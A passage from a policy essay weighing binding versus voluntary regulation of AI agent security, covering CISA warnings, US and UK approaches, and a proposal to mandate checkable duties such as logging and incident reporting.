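Some of the same evidence supports waiting. If reliable validation is nearly impossible, a law that required agents to be "secure" would leave companies guessing how to comply and let regulators punish whoever happened to be attacked. Companies might respond by producing paperwork, as some shops did with PCI DSS. Large developers could afford this more easily than small ones, so an early rule might strengthen the companies it was meant to restrain. A rule could also make a poor design mandatory. If a government had required the first version of MCP in 2024, developers would have had to use a protocol with no method for checking the permissions of remote tools.

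Binding rules would not stop people who already break the law. In early December, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warned that attackers were using agent-based toolkits against federal agencies, state and local governments, and essential services. The agency had responded to many such incidents. It found that the tools made attacks faster and more widespread but exploited the same weaknesses as before, and it advised organisations to install security updates promptly and strengthen their logins. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a rule on agents, but a weaker reason to reject one, since laws that require honest companies to identify themselves make it easier to notice those who do not.

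The US administration favours voluntary standards. At the February panel, Austin Mayron said that the government had refounded its AI Safety Institute as CAISI to signal a shift from safety principles towards standards and innovation. He stressed that NIST had never been a regulator. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. Participation in the clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June is also voluntary.

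The administration has also tried to limit binding state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, arguing that companies should not face 50 different sets of rules. That concern is reasonable for agents, whose requests often cross state borders, but it supports a single national law at least as well as no law. The administration may be moving toward national rules on one point, since its task force reported progress in November on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents.

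Britain combines the two approaches. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. It is also promoting a cybersecurity bill that would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would impose tougher fines. The bill was not written for agents, but it might require a hospital to report an attack that hijacked its agent and caused serious disruption.

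Much of the disagreement becomes easier to handle if governments consider each duty separately. Inspectors can already check whether a deployer kept its logs for 90 days, reported an incident by the deadline and has its agent sign its requests, but they cannot yet establish that an agent will resist every hidden instruction. A legislature could make the duties that inspectors can check compulsory for companies above a certain size, and leave security against hidden instructions to voluntary standards, insurers and courts until better tests exist. It would also have to limit when a website can use an agent's identity to exclude a competitor, the problem that Amazon's dispute with Perplexity exposed.
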